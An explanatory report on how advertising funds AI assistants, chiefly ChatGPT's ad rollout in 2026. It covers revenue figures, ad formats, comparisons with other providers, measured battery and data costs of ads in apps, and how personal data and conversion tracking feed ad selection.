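# Advertising-funded AI assistants: hidden costs to users and the pull toward engagement

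## How advertising came to pay for AI assistants

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI runs; others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Since February 2026, OpenAI has recovered part of ChatGPT's cost by showing advertisements to people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. An *ad-supported assistant* is an assistant, or a tier of one, that earns its provider money by showing users advertisements. An *ad-free tier* is a version of the same assistant without advertisements, usually sold by subscription.

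Advertising has funded free apps, search engines and social media for decades. Critics complain that these products have drawbacks users do not see, and that a company selling its users' attention to advertisers has a reason to hold that attention and to favour those advertisers. Neither complaint necessarily applies to AI assistants, which cost far more to run than a news feed and which people consult for advice as well as amusement.

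### Ways to fund an assistant

A provider can charge users a monthly subscription. In January 2026, ChatGPT's plans cost $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). A provider can also charge by usage, as it usually does for software developers who build a model into their own products. With advertising, a third party pays to reach the user. The remaining method is cross-subsidy, in which a company with another profitable business runs the assistant to protect or support that business. Google, for instance, puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews into its search results, and Goldman describes the ads around them as essential to carrying its $265 billion-a-year advertising business into the age of AI.

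Most large providers mix these methods. OpenAI lists advertising as one of its sources of income, alongside consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses and usage fees (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, OpenAI, 2026). Investors have covered the costs that this income does not. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

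Free users are expensive because an assistant has to generate every reply afresh on specialised chips. A newspaper's website can send the same stored article to a million readers at little extra cost, but a person who sends an assistant twice as many messages uses roughly twice as much of the provider's computing. Subscribers' fees help cover that cost, but free users bring in no revenue unless an advertiser pays.

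Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence how much its free users cost the company. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs that year at more than $9 billion. Those figures cover the whole company, and OpenAI did not disclose how its users divide between free and paid plans. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

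### From last resort to 89 countries

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" (The Business Index, *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion*, 2026). On 2 December 2025 he stopped all work on advertising with an internal "code red" directive, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Six weeks later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States.

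OpenAI said ads would help keep ChatGPT available for free or at affordable prices. Goldman emphasizes the expense of running the most advanced models and the appeal of a new source of income. Both explanations can be true, since a company that earns money from free users can afford to keep more of them.

The test began on 9 February 2026 for logged-in adults in the United States. At first only large advertisers could take part, because OpenAI required a commitment of at least $200,000. Within six weeks the business had more than $100 million in annualized revenue and more than 600 advertisers, according to Reuters figures cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. An annualized figure, or run rate, scales income from a recent period up to twelve months, so it can mislead when that period was unusual.

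In March, about 85% of American users on the Free and Go plans were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day, according to AllMind's *OpenAI surpasses $100 million in annualized ChatGPT ad revenue*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The *ad load*, or the amount of advertising per unit of use, was therefore low, and OpenAI could earn more from the same users by raising it.

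In May OpenAI let American businesses of nearly any kind buy ads directly through an online tool, and by then ads in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported. The company extended ads to eight more countries between spring and August, then to 31 in Europe at once, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) called its largest expansion so far. On 31 August the company announced that ad revenue had reached an annualized $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch.

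By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The second number is cumulative, so it includes businesses that tried the service and left. Even so, it had grown about fivefold since late August, when The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put it at 20,000. (The Information gives 83 countries instead of 89, but it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 to that yields OpenAI's figure.)

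The newest figures come from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who said in early December that the advertising business had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and reached an annual rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is safer to use because the higher one extrapolates from one peak day of sales, and Friar warned against treating it as a stable norm, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026).

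Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. Landymore puts the company's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, so advertising at its pre-holiday pace supplied roughly 4% of it. That pace, $2 billion a year, comes to about $1.70 for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. The average understates what OpenAI earns from each person who sees ads, because the 1.2 billion includes subscribers on ad-free tiers and people in countries without ads. But the gap is still wide, which gives OpenAI a strong reason both to sell subscriptions and to make each free user worth more to advertisers.

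OpenAI is also under considerable pressure to increase its ad revenue. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported a target of $2.5 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI will almost certainly miss that target if it refers to money collected during the year, because the annual run rate passed $1 billion only in August, but it could still reach an annual pace of $2.5 billion. The company's total revenue barely moved in October and November. When Forlini (2026) covered the slowdown in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, OpenAI pointed to advertising as one of its newer businesses, and a spokesman quoted by Landymore said that it was "scaling rapidly". Advertising has become part of what OpenAI tells investors as it prepares for a possible public share offering.

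### What a ChatGPT user sees

The basic ad in ChatGPT is a small box below the answer, labelled as sponsored and visually separate from it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates this with advice on planning a potluck dinner, followed by a listing for an enchilada kit with its price and cooking time. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the choice of ad depends mainly on the conversation: a language model interprets what the user is trying to do, and the system runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI maintains that none of this affects the answer, a claim it calls *answer independence*.

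Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete the data OpenAI holds about their ads, and switch off personalisation. When the test began, OpenAI said it would keep ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics, and would not show them to users who say they are under 18 or who its systems predict are under 18.

Ads in ChatGPT are no longer limited to a box below the answer. In October OpenAI introduced larger visual ads, and its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows them appearing while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes the change as bringing advertising into the processing time between prompts, while the user waits. In September the company began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news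 report that draws on Reuters. An agent is an assistant that can take actions as well as answer, and a sponsored one would be much harder to separate from the service around it than a labelled box.

Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, whose subscribers see them despite paying $8 a month. The Plus, Pro, business and school plans have no ads. OpenAI has promised that some ad-free plan will always exist, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company left open the possibility of extending ads to other paid tiers.

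Free users can also turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages per day. This arrangement is unusual because users give up messages, rather than money, to avoid ads. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many messages they lose, so the trade is hard to judge from outside. At January's prices, an American can use ChatGPT free with ads, free without ads but with fewer messages, for $8 with ads, or for $20 without them.

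In March OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. It published no figures for either claim. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence of satisfaction, because people who ignore an ad do not dismiss it.

### Where other companies stand

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) has the fullest comparison, based on a review of the companies' official documentation in May 2026. The table follows that survey and adds other reporting on Google's Gemini app and on Amazon. ChatGPT's advertising changed a great deal between May and December, and some of these positions may have changed too.

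| Company and product | Paid ads inside the product | Other commercial ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google: AI Overviews | Yes, above and below the summary, and within it in some markets | Ads come from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns |
| Google: Gemini app | No official documentation of any; in January Google said it had no current plans for them | Google's search advertising business |
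| Microsoft: Copilot | Yes, below the answer, with a line explaining the link to the conversation | Ads come from existing Microsoft campaigns |
| Meta: Meta AI | None disclosed | A shopping mode; conversations may shape the ads that people see in Meta's other apps |
| Amazon: Alexa and Rufus | Outside Qiu and Mei's survey | A large digital advertising business, as SiliconANGLE notes |
| xAI: Grok | No official documentation of any | None listed |
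| Perplexity | No; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | Users can buy products directly in the service |
| Anthropic: Claude | No, with a public commitment to stay ad-free | The commitment also rules out unsolicited product placement |

An assistant can serve an advertising business without showing ads. Meta AI is the clearest example, because what a person says to it may help Meta choose ads for that person elsewhere. For some purposes, it would therefore be wrong to group Meta AI with ad-free assistants. Google's AI Overviews show ads to all users by default, so there is no ad-free tier to compare them with. ChatGPT is the most useful case for study because OpenAI offers it both with and without ads.

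Anthropic has made its refusal to carry ads a selling point, and ran a series of Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to carry them. Landymore describes Anthropic as dominating the market for business customers, who pay for what they use. That income makes refusing ads easier, because the company has less need to earn money from people who pay nothing.

### The argument in four premises

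The case against ad-supported assistants combines the two old complaints about advertising. Stated in full, it needs four premises.

1. Ad-supported software costs its users things that they do not see. A *hidden cost* is a cost of using a product that the user bears but cannot easily see or measure. Battery charge, mobile data and personal information are the usual candidates. Apps and websites have carried ads for long enough that researchers can measure much of this directly.

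2. Those costs carry over to assistants. There are reasons to doubt it, since an assistant does most of its computing in the provider's data centre and a labelled box is a light thing to load. There are also reasons to expect worse. People explain their goals and constraints to an assistant in a detail that they would never type into a search box.

3. Advertising revenue rewards behaviour that users would not choose. The behaviour in question is of two kinds: raising *engagement*, meaning measured use such as messages sent or days returned, and *steering*, which means shaping an answer so that the user becomes more likely to choose a sponsor's product. The standard is what users would endorse on reflection, which can differ from what they click on or come back to. Without some such standard, longer use might only show that the product is good.

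4. A paid assistant lacks that reward. A Plus subscriber pays $20 whether they send ten messages in a month or a thousand, and the thousand cost OpenAI more to answer. But subscribers who stop using a service tend to cancel it, so a subscription business also has a reason to keep people coming back.

The claim that ads impose hidden costs on an assistant's users is separate from the claim that ads change how the assistant behaves, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. Even if ads reward a company for bad behaviour, the company may decline to pursue that reward out of principle or for fear of losing its users' trust. OpenAI's defence relies on this possibility. It says that it optimises answers for helpfulness alone and that subscriptions remain its long-term priority.

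## What ads in software cost in battery, data and computing

When an app shows an ad, the phone has to download it, draw it on the screen and often report back to the company that supplied it. This uses the owner's electricity, network data and processor time. Researchers have measured this use in apps and on websites since at least 2010, so it is the best-documented part of the case against ad-supported software, but the findings carry over poorly to assistants.

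### What counts as a hidden cost

Users cannot easily see or measure how much battery, data and computing power ads use, so researchers run the same software with and without ads and calculate the difference. This difference excludes power that the screen would have used anyway.

A subscription fee is a price, because the user sees it before agreeing to pay. A *nuisance cost* is the enjoyment or usefulness a person loses by seeing an ad, and the person usually notices it at once. A side effect on others falls on people outside the exchange. For example, auctions for ad space use electricity in data centres, which the phone's owner does not pay for. AlgorithmWatch's *The Costly Backbone of Consumerism* cites an estimate by the environmental group Global Action Plan that online advertising accounts for about 1% of the world's energy consumption, mostly through bids that never lead to an ad.

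A banner ad that covers a photograph annoys the person looking at it and also drains the battery, but only the drain is hidden. A phone's settings may show how much power or data an app has used, but not how much of that went to ads.

### Ads in Android apps

In 2015, Gui, Mcilroy and colleagues measured how much battery, data and computing ads used in 21 popular Android apps, in *Truth in Advertising*. They chose the apps from 10,750 highly ranked ones, picking apps that were updated often and showed ads from Google's mobile network. The apps covered 14 categories, including weather, news, music and photography.

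The researchers made the ad-free versions themselves. They converted each app into editable code, deleted the calls to the ad network, and rebuilt the app. They then checked that no ads appeared and looked for remaining traffic to ad servers. They had to leave 141 of the 716 ad-related calls partly in place because other code depended on them, so their measurements of the resources ads used may be slightly too low. They also converted and rebuilt the version with ads, so any side effects of the process applied to both versions.

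Next they used each app for one and a half to four minutes, recorded every tap, and replayed the recording on both versions. Where a missing ad had shifted the buttons, they moved the taps to match. They ran each test four times on a Samsung Galaxy S II connected to a power meter.

On average, the apps with ads used 48% more processor time, 16% more energy and 79% more network data, though the increases varied widely between apps.

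| Extra use in the version with ads | Lowest app | Median app | Highest app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 6% | 56% | 84% |
| Memory | 3% | 22% | 37% |
| Energy | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| Network data | 4% | 97% | 100% |

Much of the spread in network data came from differences in how much the apps themselves used the network. The four apps with the smallest percentages used it most, and two of them played songs during the test, so ads added little to their large totals.

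The percentages probably understate the difference that ads made. Gui and colleagues describe them as increases over the ad-free version, but they look more like shares of the total for the version with ads. No app exceeds 100% for network data, and the researchers take 100% to mean that nearly all of an app's traffic came from ads. The increase over the ad-free version would then be far above 100%. Median processor utilisation was almost three times as high with ads (20%) as without (7%), which also suggests that the percentages are shares. If they are, an app at the 79% average for network data used nearly five times as much data as it would have without ads, and one at the 16% average for energy used 19% more energy.

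The study also converted its results into money and battery life. Ads added a median of 243,671 bytes per session, or about a quarter of a megabyte, which would have cost 1.7 cents at the 7 cents per megabyte that the American carrier AT&T charged in 2013. Only people who paid for data by the megabyte, or who had used up their allowance, would have paid this. *‘Free’ apps may not be so free after all* (Perkins, 2015), a summary of the study for the University of Southern California, omits this condition and gives 1.7 cents as the cost of each use.

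The study's battery estimates are based on a full charge that lasts 2.5 hours without ads. It would last 2.1 hours with the median app's ads and 1.7 hours with the worst app's. (If the energy percentages are increases rather than shares, the correct figures are about 2.2 and 1.9 hours.) Users lose battery life but almost no money on electricity, because even the worst app's ads added only about 50 joules per session.

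To see whether users had noticed these effects, Gui and colleagues also searched 2,964 one-star and two-star reviews for complaints about ads, battery life, speed and data. Only one reviewer directly blamed ads for draining power, in an app where ads accounted for roughly 20% of energy use. Five apps whose ads used more energy received no such complaint. Some of their users may have noticed the drain and not cared, but the pattern is consistent with users being unable to trace it to ads.

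The study was limited to one phone model, which went on sale in 2011, and to short sessions designed to exercise as many functions as possible, which is not how people normally use an app. The main test covered only Google's ad network. A smaller check on four apps that added Amazon's or MoPub's ads gave figures of 15% to 20% for energy and 14% to 70% for data, within the range of the original results.

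Saborido, Khomh and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehension of Ads-supported and Paid Android Applications*, compared 20 paid apps with the ad-supported versions that people could download instead. On an LG Nexus 4 phone, they opened each app's main screen and left it there for 100 seconds, repeating the test 30 times. On average, the ad-supported versions used 21% more power, 93% more network data, 42% more memory and 6% more processor time. The differences were statistically significant for every app and every measure, except memory use in one app.

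The data percentage is also almost certainly a share of the free version's data use, rather than an increase over the paid version's. In one weather app, the free version used 14.43 megabytes and the paid version used 0.06. That app alone would raise the average increase above 1,000%.

This comparison is closer to a real purchase than deleting the ad code, but it isolates the effect of ads less well, because six of the paid apps had extra features and six still contained code from ad networks. Saborido and colleagues also reinstalled the apps between runs, so the phone could not reuse ads it had already downloaded. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the data figures.

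On average, people downloaded the ad-supported versions 113 times as often as the paid ones, even though they rated the paid versions higher. Most people may consider somewhat shorter battery life a fair exchange for a free app. It is equally possible that they chose by price without knowing that the ads would shorten battery life.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

InternetRetailing's *… but ads consume nearly a quarter of battery power, finds survey* reported an earlier estimate, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, that ads took 23% of a typical app's energy and 65% of the energy it used for communication. This was mostly because apps fetched a new ad every 12 to 120 seconds. Each fetch turned on the phone's 3G radio, which then stayed on for about 25 seconds more, so even a small ad could use a lot of power.

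Most of the recent measurements concern websites. In *A Scoping Review of Methods to Measure the Energy and Carbon Footprint*, Bonfils and Becker (2026) examined 15 studies of web advertising and tracking, 12 of them from the previous five years. They found no research that tracked the footprint over time, and none of the 15 studies repeated the earlier comparisons of Android apps on a current phone. So there is no direct evidence on whether the gap found in those comparisons has shrunk.

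In a 2024 experiment that Bonfils and Becker describe, Petalotis and colleagues copied nine websites, made versions without ads and without analytics (the code that records what visitors do), and loaded the copies on Android phones. According to the summary in *Ten Years of Teaching Empirical Software Engineering* (2024), ads significantly raised energy use in both browsers tested, Chrome and Opera, with a large effect size. Analytics raised it in Chrome but not in Opera. Ads and analytics had only a small effect on how long the full page took to load.

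Tests of ad blockers have found very different energy savings. *Exploring Privacy and Security as Drivers for Environmental Sustainability* (2025) measured a 0.72-watt drop in power from an average of 24.24 watts, or about 3%, with Pi-hole, which stops a computer from contacting known ad servers. Khan and colleagues, whose work Bonfils and Becker review, reported savings of up to 44% from a browser with a built-in blocker. Pearce's *Energy conservation with open source ad blockers* found that pages also loaded between 11% and 28.5% faster, depending on the blocker.

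The choice of websites probably explains some of this variation. In *Investigating how using uBlock Origin affects energy consumption*, the blocker saved significant energy on pages with a moderate or large number of ads, but not on pages with few. An assistant that shows one ad card below an answer resembles the pages with few ads.

The price of data fell between the two Android studies. Gui and colleagues used an AT&T price equivalent to about $70 per gigabyte, while Saborido and colleagues used $15. At the lower price, an ad that used the same amount of data would have cost a user paying for data nearly 80% less.

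### What a year of ads might cost

Saborido and colleagues provide enough detail to estimate a yearly bill. They calculated that one ad used 0.21 megabytes of data and 13.98 joules of energy. The number of ads a person sees is the time spent in the app divided by the interval between ads, so the yearly data cost is

yearly data = (seconds of use per day ÷ seconds between ads) × 365 × data per ad.

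Suppose someone uses an ad-supported app for 30 minutes a day and a new ad loads every 60 seconds, the most common setting in the researchers' sample. Suppose also that all the data is metered at the study's price of $15 per gigabyte and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | 30 per day × 365 | 10,950 |
| Data | 10,950 × 0.21 MB | 2.3 GB |
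| Data charge | 2.3 GB × $15 | about $34.50 |
| Energy | 10,950 × 13.98 J | 0.043 kWh |
| Electricity charge | 0.043 kWh × $0.20 | less than 1 cent |

The ads would also use about 1.5% of a Nexus 4's battery capacity each day.

The bill depends almost entirely on how the person pays for data. At $2 per gigabyte it would fall to $4.60, and on Wi-Fi or an unlimited plan it would be less than a cent. But for someone who pays $15 per gigabyte, the free version of an app can cost more than the paid one. One of the paid apps, a PDF reader, cost $3.49, and Saborido and colleagues calculated that the free version's ad traffic alone would cost more than that over 19 hours of use beyond the data allowance.

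The estimate is rough. It applies 2016 figures to a full year of use, and the figure for data per ad is probably too high because the phone could not reuse earlier downloads.

### Which costs carry over to an assistant

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, an ad consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. The phone has to download and display all of this, but the way the ad arrives removes some of the work that made ads in older apps use so much battery, data and computing power.

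AI Beat (2026) summarised a technical analysis of the traffic between a web browser and ChatGPT. The ad came in the same data stream as the answer, without a separate request, so the connection was already active when it arrived. The ad's images came from an OpenAI server. Sending an ad with a reply also avoids the old problem of an app waking the phone's radio every minute to replace a banner while the user is idle.

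ChatGPT ads are likely to use little of a phone's data and battery in absolute terms. If each used as much data and energy as one of the ads from 2016, one ad a day would add 77 megabytes and 1.4 watt-hours over a year. The data would cost $1.15 at $15 per gigabyte. Few users saw an ad on any given day in early 2026, so one a day is not a low assumption.

The same cost could look alarming as a percentage. A written answer uses very little data, so a single product image might multiply the size of a conversation while adding only a fraction of a megabyte. The opposite happened with the music apps, which used so much data themselves that the ads looked small.

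An ad that downloads little data may still use a lot of battery. In another study that Bonfils and Becker review, González-Cabañas and colleagues measured the energy a device needs to display individual ads and found that it did not depend on how much data the ad contained. ChatGPT's ads are also getting larger, as the newer visual format that OpenAI is testing holds several images.

Tapping an ad uses more battery, data and computing because the phone then loads the advertiser's website, which may have its own ads and trackers. OpenAI offers advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code for their sites that helps them measure whether a campaign worked. This code runs in the visitor's browser, as analytics code does, so the Chrome result from 2024 suggests that it could use some extra energy, which a test of the ChatGPT app alone would miss.

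Other work moves to the data centre, where a language model and an auction select the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes another model that writes a neutral introduction for each ad. An ad-free answer requires none of this. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI has signed deals with two advertising technology firms whose software lets advertisers set budgets and bid for ChatGPT ads. Some of the bidding therefore also involves other companies' computers.

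OpenAI and its partners pay for this computing, so it is not a hidden cost to the user. The electricity use can still affect others, but no one outside the companies can say how much. Bonfils and Becker found almost no measurements of the server resources that advertising uses, and they say the secrecy of corporate infrastructure makes such measurements difficult.

OpenAI says its ad system runs separately from the one that writes answers, so a delay or failure in the ad system does not hold up the reply. If an ad is not ready in time, a final check can drop it, according to EconoTimes. In the 2015 study, ads made eight apps take 7% longer on average to respond to users' actions. OpenAI's design should prevent a similar delay in an answer's arrival, although the phone still has to display any ad it receives. Outsiders could check OpenAI's account by timing replies with ads on and off.

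No published study appears to have measured the battery, data or processor use of an ad-supported assistant on a user's device. The closest work, Duprat's *The Thermodynamic Efficiency Inversion* (2026), models the energy used by a chatbot session and by a web search session with ads. The chatbot used less energy, but its advantage disappeared for simple queries on fixed Wi-Fi and reversed for reasoning models, which do more computing before they answer. Duprat calculated these results from figures in earlier research and did not measure a device. Only the search session had ads, so the results cannot show how much energy ads add to a chatbot.

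The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Because OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn ads off, researchers could send the same prompts from the same phone with ads on and off, much as Gui and colleagues replayed their recorded taps. They would need many repetitions, because ChatGPT's answers vary in length and most may carry no ad. They would also have to compare equal numbers of messages, or the lower message limit with ads off would make ads appear to use more resources than they do.

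## What users pay in personal data

Ads in ChatGPT use personal information, because OpenAI chooses them largely from what the user has been discussing. People who describe users as "paying with their data" usually mean this kind of use.

### In what sense data is a payment

An app developer can earn money by charging for a download or by collecting information that helps advertisers reach likely customers. *Money and Privacy* (Kummer and Schulte, 2014) treats these as alternatives, so a developer who gives an app away may collect data instead of a fee. The data is then a kind of payment, because the user gives the company something it values in exchange for the product.

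Unlike a subscription, personal data has no visible price. A free user who mentions a planned house move cannot tell which ads that detail will influence, for how long, or what advertisers will pay because of it. Researchers' estimates of its value depend on how they ask. Kummer and Schulte cite a survey in which people wanted about $4 for the information they typically share with app developers. They also cite experiments in which people would pay much less to protect their information than they demanded to give it up.

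*The Price is (Not) Right* (Han, Reyes and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research in which participants accepted that advertising supports free content but did not see their data as part of the exchange.

Data also differs from money in that a company can use it repeatedly. OpenAI could use one conversation to choose an ad today and to train a model next month. The user still has the information, so sharing it does not leave them poorer the way spending $20 does. Whether sharing harms them depends on what happens to the data later. It may lead to a helpful ad, or it may leak and do serious damage. In some of the economic models that Kummer and Schulte review, sellers use a customer's purchase history to set a personalised price.

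Users can also disclose other people's personal data. A ChatGPT user who connects their phone's address book uploads details of contacts who may never have used the service, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). Facebook's policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025). Someone who asks an assistant how to support a colleague through a bankruptcy discloses the colleague's finances, and the colleague gets nothing in exchange.

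### What free and paid apps collect

Kummer and Schulte, of the German economic research institute ZEW, collected details of about 300,000 apps from Google's Android store in 2012. At that time, an app had to declare before installation which of 136 permissions it wanted, such as access to the user's contacts or location. The researchers classified 13 of these permissions as relevant to privacy.

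Free apps requested an average of 1.16 privacy-relevant permissions, compared with 0.39 for paid apps. About 33% of free apps and 10% of paid apps requested the user's location, while 38% of free apps and 14% of paid apps requested the permission that reveals a phone's unique identity.

Those averages compare different apps, so they could partly reflect the kinds of app that developers give away. Kummer and Schulte also compared free and paid versions of the same app. They reasoned that if the paid version works without a permission, the free version doesn't need it to function and probably requests it to make money. In most pairs, both versions requested the same number of privacy-relevant permissions. Among more than 600 pairs that differed only in showing ads, the free version requested at least one extra permission in over 200 pairs, while the paid version requested more in only two.

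Han and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2019, and their results look much less favourable to paid apps. They bought the paid versions of 5,877 free Android apps, at an average price of $2.35. They inspected the code of both versions for permissions and third-party libraries, which are ready-made code from other companies for tasks such as graphics, crash reports or advertising. They then ran each pair side by side on identical phones, sent both the same random taps and swipes, and recorded what data left the phones.

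| What the free version did | Pairs where it did so | Paid version did all the same | Paid version did none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included third-party libraries | 5,680 | 45% | 6% |
| Requested "dangerous" permissions | 2,887 | 74% | Not stated |
| Sent sensitive data to remote servers | 1,599 | 32% | 52% |

"Dangerous" is Android's label for permissions that guard sensitive data or functions. The last row matters most for privacy, because an app may never run a library it contains or use a permission it holds. A paid app counted as the same only if it sent the same types of data to the same destinations as the free one. Both versions probably shared more data than the tests recorded, because random tapping misses many of the screens a person would reach.

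The researchers also surveyed 998 Americans about an imaginary 99-cent, ad-free version of a popular app such as Instagram. On a five-point scale, participants tended to expect the paid version to share less data with advertisers and other companies. But when they answered in their own words, only 29% described a difference in how the two versions would treat personal data, whereas 86% had mentioned ads when asked how the apps would differ. People who pay may therefore do so more often to avoid ads than to protect their privacy.

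### How both findings can be true

Kummer and Schulte asked whether the free or paid version collects more when the two differ, while Han and colleagues emphasised how often the versions are the same. Both studies found many identical pairs. Han and colleagues' data also show the imbalance that Kummer and Schulte found, with free versions more often requesting access that their paid counterparts did not. In 209 pairs only the free version requested access to the phone's identity and status, and in 53 pairs only the paid version did. For approximate location, the numbers were 208 and 54.

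The headline figure also depends on which permissions a study counts. The most common dangerous permission in the 2019 sample allowed an app to write to the phone's shared storage, which many apps need to save files. Only 15% of paid versions dropped it, while 39% dropped approximate location when the free version had requested it. Kummer and Schulte did not count storage access as relevant to privacy, so their comparison gave more weight to the permissions that developers remove more often.

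The trackers that developers leave in paid apps are often analytics services. Crashlytics, a Google service that reports crashes and records how people use an app, remained in 346 of the 406 paid versions whose free counterparts contacted it, while the advertising company Criteo remained in only four of 199. Facebook and the game-engine company Unity, which both have advertising businesses as well as other services, also remained in most of the paid versions.

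Paying for an app therefore often reduced data collection, but not always, and buyers could not easily check. An ad-free assistant could likewise drop the advertising system and keep the rest of its data collection.

### How ChatGPT uses data to choose an ad

Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone on the free plan who wants help choosing a mattress. To choose an ad, OpenAI's system can use the request and the person's general location, language and type of device. According to OpenAI's help page on ads, any other data it uses depends on whether the person has switched on ad personalisation.

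| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Used | Used, including answers that ChatGPT has tailored to the person |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Ads the person has clicked or hidden | Not used | Used |
| Past chats and saved memories | Not used | Used, unless the person switches this off separately |

ChatGPT's memory is its record of facts and preferences from earlier conversations. If the mattress buyer once mentioned a small flat and a tight budget, personalisation could favour an ad for a cheap folding bed. Clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, and by default the assistant cannot see the ads. But if a person uses "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss an ad, ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats.

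The default setting for ad personalisation has varied. When the American test began in February 2026, OpenAI said that it matched ads to the current topic, past chats and past ad interactions. In August, Help Net Security reported that personalised ads would begin only after a user opted in. Personalised ads were not initially available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

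OpenAI bans ads near sensitive topics, but its help page does not address whether a conversation about health could influence an ad in a later chat about something else. OpenAI states in its US privacy policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, which may rule this out.

Keeping ads away from children also requires personal data. OpenAI predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT.

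### What advertisers receive

OpenAI says that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Advertisers get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. If someone uses an ad to message a business directly, the business sees those messages.

A click can still reveal something about a conversation, even if OpenAI does not share it. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe when their ads would be relevant. If a lender aims an ad at people asking how to combine their debts, anyone who clicks it and fills in a form tells the lender who they are, and the lender can guess what they had been discussing. OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting when it launched the test, and these should limit how specific such guesses can be.

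### What advertisers send to OpenAI

*Conversion tracking* links an ad to what the user later does, such as buying from the advertiser's site. It lets advertisers judge whether their ads lead to sales, and it also sends personal data from advertisers to OpenAI. Promises about what advertisers receive do not cover this data.

OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes how OpenAI can link a purchase to an earlier tap on an ad. When a person taps an ad, OpenAI adds a reference code to the address of the advertiser's page. The OpenAI pixel, the tracking code on that page, stores the reference in a browser cookie. If the person returns and makes a purchase, the pixel reports it to OpenAI with the reference.

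OpenAI offers "automatic advanced matching" for cases where the cookie is missing, perhaps because the buyer switched from a phone to a laptop. The pixel detects details that customers type into forms on the advertiser's site, converts each one into a hash (a fixed-length code that hides the original text) and sends the hash to OpenAI. Hashing does not make the details anonymous to a company that already has them. The same email address always produces the same hash, so a company that knows the address can calculate the hash and match the records. OpenAI made this feature the default for new pixels and scheduled the same change for existing pixels on 17 August 2026, though advertisers can opt out.

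Advertisers can also report sales from their own computers, without relying on the buyer's browser. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Conversions API*, a report can contain a hashed email address, city, postcode, IP address, the items bought and the amount paid. It can cover purchases made online, in shops or by phone. Advertisers can exclude a report from "future user-level personalization", but the exclusion is off by default. The option suggests that OpenAI uses purchase records, or may later use them, to choose ads for individuals as well as to count sales.

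In 2026 OpenAI connected its ad system to measurement companies including LiveRamp, Hightouch, Northbeam and Triple Whale. OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* describes their services, which range from reporting what a campaign cost to estimating how many sales would not have happened without it. Some also pass sales records to OpenAI. LiveRamp can include purchases in physical shops, and it attaches a hashed email address to identify the buyer, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads get its first conversion API partner in LiveRamp*. A person could therefore see an ad in ChatGPT, buy the product in a shop without mentioning the ad, and still appear in the campaign's results.

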